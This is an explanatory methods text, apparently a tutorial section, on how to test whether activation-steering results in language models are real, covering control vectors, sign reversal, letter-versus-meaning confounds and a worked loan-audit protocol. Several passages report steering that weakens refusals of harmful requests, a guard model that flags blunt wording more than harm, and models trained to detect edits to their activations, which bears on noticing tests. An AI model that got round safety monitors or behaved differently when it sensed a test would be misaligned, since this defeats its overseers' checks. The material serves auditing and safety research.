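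The median was 0.59 for a Llama model and 0.94 for a Qwen model. The next table shows how much further, on average, the real edit moved the state than each control did.

| Control | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions of equal size, same tokens | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| The same change at an unrelated position | 0.44 | 0.88 |
| The donor's states in scrambled token order | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| A change of equal size from a mismatched donor | 0.22 | 0.37 |

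The mismatched donor, taken from another family of prompts, came closest to the real edit in both models. A comparison with random directions alone would have made the advantage of the right content look about twice as large. Yu and colleagues also recorded the control that moved the state furthest for each family of prompts. The medians were 0.38 and 0.61, about two thirds of the real effect. Much of the movement towards the donor evidently doesn't need the matching operation.

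The real edit still clearly beat every control, which is good evidence that its content matters. But the agents in this test never acted, so this is evidence about a later hidden state, not about what an agent would do.

### Reversing the sign

Subtracting the vector provides another control. If adding it raises a score and subtracting it lowers the score by as much, general disturbance can't be the main cause. A researcher can split the result into two parts:

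signed part = (effect of adding − effect of subtracting) / 2

unsigned part = (effect of adding + effect of subtracting) / 2

| Outcome | Adding | Subtracting | Signed part | Unsigned part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sycophancy score, Qwen3-14B | 4.23 | −3.90 | 4.07 | 0.17 |
| Harmful answers, points | 2.17 | −9.31 | 5.74 | −3.57 |
| Social events in OLMo, points | 17.13 | −24.36 | 20.75 | −3.62 |
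| Social events in Gemma, points | −11.68 | −13.88 | 1.10 | −12.78 |

The last row comes from a pilot by Jung and colleagues with Gemma-4-31B, whose hidden states predicted social events about as well as OLMo's did. Adding and subtracting the vector both reduced social events, and most of the stories degenerated, so subtracting the vector only appeared to work because it damaged the output.

For harmful answers and for OLMo's stories, the unsigned part is negative, like the effect of the random vector in the same study. This is consistent with disturbance causing part of each reduction. But a limit on the scale can produce the same pattern, because a harmful rate of 79% has more room to fall than to rise.

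If a vector's effect reverses when α changes sign, that doesn't establish that the effect is specific to that vector. At small doses, the effect of any vector is proportional to α, so a random vector's effect reverses too. Establishing specificity also requires comparing the size of the vector's effect with the size of the effects random vectors produce.

### How many draws, and on which data

The number of control vectors limits how strong the evidence can be. With one random vector, the smallest possible p-value is 1/2. With 20, as in the X-ray study, it is 1/21, or 0.048, before any correction. An early version of STEERCHECK used 100 draws from each of three families. The smallest possible corrected p-value was then 3/101, or about 0.03, so no vector could have met the threshold of 0.01. Meeting it with three families requires at least 300 draws from each.

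Testing more prompts can't replace testing more random vectors. Jung and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the comparison between their social vector and a random vector, based on 100 stories per condition. The effects of these two vectors therefore very likely differ, but the result is little evidence of how another random vector would behave.

Each extra comparison raises the chance of a false positive. With 12 independent tests of vectors that do nothing, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 46%. At one of the lower strengths in the story experiment, both 95% confidence intervals excluded zero, but the p-value was 0.055 after Holm's correction for the two directions. Jung and colleagues corrected within each strength but not across all six, so they treat the comparison across strengths as descriptive.

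Choosing the layer and strength involves far more comparisons than most results tables show. Farina and colleagues tried five layers and nine strengths for each vector, or 45 combinations. If all 45 were equally good and their errors independent, the best would still look about 2.2 standard errors better than it was. They avoided this inflation by using 100 images to choose the combination, another 100 to choose the cut-off, and the 624 test images to measure performance. Yu and colleagues likewise used 20 families of prompts to choose the layer for their donor experiment and reported results on 20 others.

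Even with separate data, the comparison with random vectors isn't entirely fair. In the X-ray study, the random vectors used the layer and strength that had worked best for the pneumonia vector, but another combination might have worked better for them. Researchers can either search for the best layer and strength for each control or, as in STEERCHECK, choose strengths without looking at the behaviour.

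### A minimal protocol

The researcher in the loan example could test her race vector in six steps:

1. Divide the applications into three sets, one for building vectors, one for choosing the layer and one for the final test. Write down the outcome measure and the threshold for success in advance.
2. Build the race vector and choose a layer. Set α so that the push equals the average difference between the two groups, and measure the KL divergence it causes on a few hundred unrelated prompts.
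3. Run a sham edit and confirm that the model's scores don't change.
4. Make 99 random vectors, 99 vectors with balanced shuffled labels, and ten mismatched vectors from applications that differ in features such as county, income or writing style. Scale each one to the same KL divergence, using only the unrelated prompts.
5. On the final set, add every vector and also subtract the race vector. Record the change in the gap between the model's scores for rejecting and approving, and check that it still gives valid answers.
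6. Compute p-values against the random and shuffled families, apply Holm's correction, and report the cosine similarity of every control with the race vector.

Suppose adding the race vector widens the gap by 0.8 in favour of rejection, and subtracting it narrows the gap by 0.7. None of the random vectors reaches 0.8, but three of the shuffled ones do. The corrected p-values are 2 × 1/100 = 0.02 for the random vectors and 4/100 = 0.04 for the shuffled ones, so the race vector passes at a threshold of 0.05. Nine of the mismatched vectors have effects below 0.3, and the income vector has an effect of 0.7.

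She can report that the effect is unlikely to come from disturbing the activations in general or from her way of building vectors, but she can't yet attribute it to race, because adding an equal amount of the income vector has nearly as large an effect.

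## Does the vector carry the concept it is named after?

Factors other than income could also explain the race vector's effect on the loan decisions. A vector can have an effect because it encodes the answer letters in the prompts it came from, encodes a writing style that accompanies the concept, or overlaps with refusal. It can also push the hidden state into one that no real text would produce. Each of these explanations needs its own test.

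### Letters or meanings

Researchers often build vectors from multiple-choice questions, where every answer has both a letter and a meaning. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a vector affects the letter or the meaning. The team used a dataset that labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given setting. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected for the chef. The prompts offered A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. The team built contrast vectors from the hidden states just before the answer, with one vector each for taboo to normal, taboo to expected and normal to expected.

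Adding the vector from taboo to expected should raise the score for C, the letter that stands for "expected". The vector could do this by favouring either the meaning "expected" or the letter C. To find out which, the team kept each vector fixed and changed the answer key. If A now means expected, B taboo and C normal, a vector that encodes the meaning raises A relative to B, while one that encodes the letter raises C relative to A.

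The table shows the change in the log-probability gap between the target and the starting answer, averaged over four models and three vectors, after subtracting the effect of random vectors.

| Meaning of A, B, C | Effect measured by letter | Effect measured by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
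| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Across the six keys, each letter has each meaning equally often, so an effect of letters alone averages to zero in the last column, and an effect of meanings alone averages to zero in the middle one. The actual averages are 3.6 for letters and 1.0 for meanings. They add up to 4.6, almost exactly the effect under the original key. Nearly four fifths of that effect therefore came from the letters, although a researcher who tested only the original key would have attributed all of it to the meaning.

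Gao and colleagues also report standardised effects, which divide the average effect by its spread across questions:

| Answer format | Standardised effect |
|---|---|
| Original letters | 4.94 |
| Meanings of A and C swapped | about 0 |
| The words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" | 5.49 |
| Invented codewords, such as "wug" for expected | 4.71 |

Vectors that still work but affect only the letters would also produce the zero. Suppose each vector raises the log-probability of its target letter by 1.5 and lowers that of its starting letter by 1.5, whatever the letters mean. After the swap, the vector from taboo to expected changes the gap between the two meanings by −3, and each of the other two vectors changes its own gap by 1.5, so the average is zero.

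The other two formats have no letters, so the vectors must also carry something else. The label-word result is weak evidence that they carry meaning, because a control vector made from the label words alone, with no scenarios, raised the target word's score by 2.62, nearly as much as the main vectors (2.85). The codewords are better evidence, since the control vector had little effect on them. But a standardised effect measures consistency as well as size. An effect of 0.5 with a spread of 0.1 scores 5, and so does an effect of 5 with a spread of 1. So the standardised effect of 4.71 doesn't show that meaning alone had almost as much influence as letters and meaning together.

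In these tests, A was always on the first line and C on the last, so the "letter" effect could have been an effect of position. The team separated them by varying the meanings, the order of the lines and the symbols (A/B/C, X/Y/Z or 1/2/3) independently:

| Model | Meaning | Symbol | Line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
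| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The symbol mattered more than the line in every model, and more than the meaning in every model except Qwen. This comparison treats Z and 3 as the same symbol as C. The effect was much weaker with the new symbols. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 for the original letters to 0.97 for X/Y/Z and 0.32 for numbers.

The letter effect was also concentrated in a small part of each vector. Gao and colleagues found the few directions to which the gaps between the letters' scores were most sensitive. Components along these directions made up 15.4% of the vectors' squared length but produced 96.3% of the letter effect, while the rest produced 1.0%.

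When the team balanced the prompts by averaging vectors built under all six keys, meaning came to matter more than the symbol in three of the four models, although the effect under the original key fell from 4.62 to 1.26. The loan researcher should likewise swap the answer letters in half of her prompts when she builds the vector, not only when she tests it. The letters may not dominate in her case, though. They did on average in a task about logical relations between sentences, but meaning dominated when the models rated actions as bad, ok or good.

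A vector that passes the letter test can still fail to change what the model writes. The team tested the published vectors of Panickssery and colleagues on Llama 2. The refusal vector strongly raised the multiple-choice score for refusing, and swapping A and B barely changed this effect, but written answers showed no increase in refusals. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice score for sycophancy but made written answers more sycophantic, by 1.1 points on a ten-point scale.

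### Harm or blunt wording

Some concepts usually come with a particular style. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, tested whether Qwen3Guard, a guard model that flags unsafe requests meant for another model, responds to blunt wording as well as to harm. The test used 647 harmful requests, each written in indirect, direct and blunt versions with the same intent.

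Using half of the requests, Karne computed the average change in the guard's hidden states from the indirect version to the blunt one. Karne then added this vector while the guard read indirect requests from the other half, without changing their text. A strength of 1 equals the average distance between the two versions. The table shows the share of requests flagged.

| Strength | Bluntness vector | Same, minus its harm component | Bluntness vector from harmless requests | Random vector |
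|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| 0.2 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.26 |

A version of the vector made from 450 harmless requests had almost the same effect as the original at full strength and produced about two thirds of the rise at half strength. A vector built from blunt harmful requests and polite harmless ones could therefore easily be mislabeled a harm vector, and it would probably still raise the flag rate more than every random vector, as the original did.

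Bluntness and harm are hard to separate inside the guard. At half strength, the harmless version moved the hidden states along the guard's harm direction about as far as the original did. Removing the harm component from the original vector left about half of its effect, which suggests that bluntness also affects the guard in some other way. Karne points out that the guard may represent harm along other directions too, so the removal may have been incomplete.

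The most useful mismatched control here is a vector built from the suspected style alone. In the loan example, the researcher could build it using only applications from white applicants, half in formal English and half in informal English. If adding this vector raised rejections as much as adding the race vector did, she would have to rebuild the race vector from pairs matched for style.

### Overlap with refusal

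A vector can also disrupt behavior unrelated to the concept it is named after. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models with contrast vectors for corrigibility, power-seeking and self-awareness. On average, all three models became more likely to comply with harmful requests when users tried to get around their safety training. An auditor who saw unsafe answers after adding a power-seeking vector could therefore mistake weakened refusals for a hidden tendency to seek power.

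Removing the standard refusal direction from the vectors helped only modestly. Li and Kasneci got better results by searching for a direction r, of length 1, and removing the vector's component along it:

v* = v − (r · v) r

The search was for an r that restored refusal of harmful requests, kept the intended effect and didn't make the model refuse harmless requests. With the repaired vectors, compliance with harmful requests returned to about its original level or fell below it, and most of the intended effect remained. The paper concludes that the part of a vector that weakens safety can largely be separated from the part that produces the intended behaviour.

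That conclusion may be too strong, because removing a component can also add something new. Suppose the second of two coordinates represents refusal, and the vector is (1, 0), so it has no effect on refusal. If the search finds r = (0.6, −0.8), then r · v is 0.6 and the repaired vector is

(1, 0) − 0.6 · (0.6, −0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

This vector now increases refusal, although the original had no component that decreased it. Something similar could have happened on the smaller Qwen model. Steering raised the share of attacks that produced unsafe answers from 24.5% to 35.0%, and the repaired vectors lowered it to 15.7%, well below the rate before steering. The repair may therefore have strengthened refusal as well as undoing the damage.

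A simple check is to test the steered model on harmful requests unrelated to the concept. If a power-seeking vector also makes the model help with tax fraud, weaker refusals are a likely explanation.

### Side effects on other behaviour

Refusal is only one of the functions that steering can disturb. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), in *SteeringSafety*, steered three models to suppress refusals, reduce made-up content or reduce bias, and measured the effects on other safety-related behaviour across 18 datasets. They summarised the side effects of an edit as

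side effects = √(average of squared changes on the untargeted datasets)

Squaring the changes keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out. For changes of 10, −10 and 0 points, the plain average is zero, but this score is 8.2.

Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and favouring particular brands, worsened most, by up to 76%. Reasoning scores hardly changed. Steering against made-up content shifted political opinions by up to 25% to the right in one case and 28% to the left in another. Steering against bias changed how often two of the models made things up, but had only a small effect on bias itself.

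The main results already exclude edits that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Side effects often more than doubled without this filter, but passing it doesn't guarantee that an edit affects only what it targets. Siu and colleagues hypothesize that superposition could explain the side effects.

A vector can have side effects and still be labeled correctly. For example, a vector for "the user is a child" should change both the model's vocabulary and its tone. To test whether a side effect comes from the concept, a researcher can express the concept in the prompt and check whether the same side effect appears. If adding a race vector makes the model more sycophantic but stating the applicant's race in the prompt doesn't, the vector probably contains something besides race.

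### A direction that works without carrying the signal

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* describes a more surprising failure, in which an edit has exactly the predicted effect through a part of the network that is normally idle. The simplest case is a network that copies its input x to its output. Its hidden state has three numbers:

h = (x, 0, x), and output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

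The first number contains the input but does not affect the output. The second is always zero, although changing it would change the output. Only the third carries the input to the output. The direction v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves out the third number. The table shows what happens when a researcher runs the network on 1 and copies in part of the hidden state from a run on 5.

| Part copied from the run on 5 | Hidden state | Output |
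|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Component along v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

Copying the component along v gives an output of 5, just as copying the third number does. But copying along v turns the difference in the unused first number into a change in the second number, which no real input ever changes. A researcher who saw only the outputs would conclude that the network stores its input along v.

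The study found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model completed short texts in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then gives some milk to someone, and it normally prefers "Mary" as the recipient. The researchers searched for single directions that would reverse this preference when they copied the component along that direction from a sentence with the names in the opposite order. In the next table, 100% would mean that the two names became equally likely.

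| Copied part | Share of the preference removed |
|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation, layer 8 | −8% |
| Best direction in that activation | 46.7% |
| Same direction without its unread part | 13.5% |
| Best direction in the residual stream | 140.7% |
| Same direction without its unread part | 127.5% |

The direction in the MLP had a much larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Most of the effect also disappeared when the researchers removed the part of the direction that the layer's output weights map to zero. The direction in the residual stream passed this test. The researchers argue that such illusions are less likely there. This is reassuring for steering because most steering vectors act on the residual stream.

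Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the practical cases to how the original study trained and evaluated its directions. The definition is hard to apply because, in the toy network, whether the direction v carries a signal depends on how one describes the first two numbers. If one describes them by their components along (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2, the first component adds x to the output and the second subtracts x, so v does carry a signal, but another signal cancels it. For an audit, both descriptions have the same consequence, because the first two numbers together contribute nothing to any ordinary output.

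A contrast vector is less vulnerable than a direction found by searching. In the toy network, subtracting the average state for small inputs from the average for large ones gives a vector of the form (d, 0, d). The second entry is 0 because the idle second number never varies in the data. In a real network, chance differences between the examples would leave a little of the idle direction in the vector, and a large α would magnify it.

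### When an edit leaves the natural range

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* gives a simple proof that copying part of one state into another can produce an unnatural state. Suppose all natural states lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) produces (1, 1), which is about 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the circle. With enough copying, unnatural states also arise for almost any other shape except a box aligned with the coordinates.

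The study also compared edited and natural hidden states in language models, mainly using the earth mover's distance, the least total movement needed to turn one cloud of points into another. States edited with mean differences, sparse autoencoders and trained directions were further from natural ones than two natural samples were from each other.

Whether this divergence matters depends on the claim. If the next layer multiplies the state by a matrix W and the unnatural part u satisfies Wu = 0, the layer computes the same result as it would without u. The divergence is harmful if it activates a normally inactive pathway that produces the expected answer for the wrong reason. It can also cause changes that the researcher's test doesn't measure. The study reduced the divergence in a 7-billion-parameter model by penalising unnatural states while training the edit, without making the edit less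 accurate.

### Was the bias already there?

An auditor usually wants to know whether the model would show a bias on inputs it could actually receive. Steering alone doesn't establish this, because any bias it brings out was already in the model in the weak sense that the unchanged weights can produce the biased text from some hidden state. The same is true of the sentences that Subramani and colleagues made GPT-2 reproduce, and nobody would call those hidden tendencies. Three tests help to answer the auditor's question.

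The first is to use small doses. In the earlier example, where a neuron stays inactive until the race component exceeds 5, adding 1 or 3 to a component of 1 changes nothing. If the model used the signal in ordinary runs, even a small addition would normally change the approval score roughly in proportion to its size. Gao and colleagues tested this by using the gradient to predict the changes in the letters' scores. The predictions correlated with the actual changes at 0.96 for α = 0.2 and at 0.83 for α = 0.8. But a proportional response doesn't confirm that a vector carries the concept it is named after, since these vectors worked mainly through the letters.

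The second test compares the edited state with natural variation. Suppose the race component averages 1 among Black applicants, with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a bell-shaped distribution. Adding 2 moves a typical applicant to 3, which only about one in 30,000 would reach naturally. Adding 10 moves the applicant to 11, which no one would reach. Checking the component alone isn't enough, because an edited state can combine ordinary values that never occur together, like a height of 1.9 metres and a weight of 40 kilograms. The researcher should also measure how far the whole edited state is from real ones.

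The strongest evidence is a natural input that shows the same behaviour. The credit audit's names provided this for gender, and the reworded requests do so for the guard model. Without any edit to its activations, Qwen3Guard flagged 40% of the 647 requests in their indirect form and 99% in their blunt form, so a change in wording alone can produce the effect seen with steering. For the loan model, the researcher could look for real applications whose hidden states are close to the edited ones and check whether the model rejects them more often than otherwise similar applications. If she finds none, the bias may still exist for inputs she didn't try, but she has no evidence that it would affect an applicant.

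### Can the model notice the edit?

All of these tests assume that the model responds to the vector's content. A model that could detect edits to its activations might respond to the editing itself. That would be a particular problem for tests like the one by Hua and colleagues, who used steering to make a model behave as it would in ordinary use, because the edit would be another sign that the model was in a test.

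Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven models to say whether a vector had been added to their activations and what concept it represented. For training, they added vectors for concepts such as "London" at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the layers. They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the added vectors and named the concept in 71.2% of cases. None of the models reported a vector when none had been added. Without this training, the models detected between 0% and 8.1% of the vectors.

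Their analysis treats natural hidden states as a bell-shaped cloud with covariance Σ, a matrix that describes how much the states vary in each direction. The ease of detecting an edit is then

signal-to-noise ratio = α · √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v)

If natural states have a standard deviation of 1 along a direction, a push of 2 gives a ratio of 2. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the direction isn't correlated with any other, the same push gives a ratio of 20. The ratio also measures how unnatural the edit is, so doses within the natural range should be harder to notice. In Gemma 2 9B, detection was near zero at strengths below 1 but exceeded 90% at a strength of 2.

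The trained models detected edits made with other methods' vectors at high rates only when those vectors pointed in a similar direction to the training vectors. They detected roughly two thirds or more of the edits when the cosine similarity was above 0.6, but 1% with vectors from principal component analysis, which had a similarity of 0.29.

Detecting an edit didn't help the models resist it. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa steered Gemma towards wrong answers to factual questions, the original model gave the intended wrong answer in 14.1% of cases and the trained model did so in 39.6%. The gap is partly because strong steering often made the original models write nonsense, which doesn't count as the intended answer. The training also damaged the models more generally. After training, Qwen2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%.

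These results show that a model can learn to notice steering, but not that current models notice it in safety tests. The low detection rates before training are only moderately reassuring, because a model may contain information about an edit without reporting it. An auditor can check for a reaction to the edit itself by adding vectors for unrelated concepts at strengths that give the same signal-to-noise ratio. If a vector for "London" changes the model's behaviour in a safety test as much as a vector for "this is not a test" does, the model may be reacting to the edit rather than to the concept.
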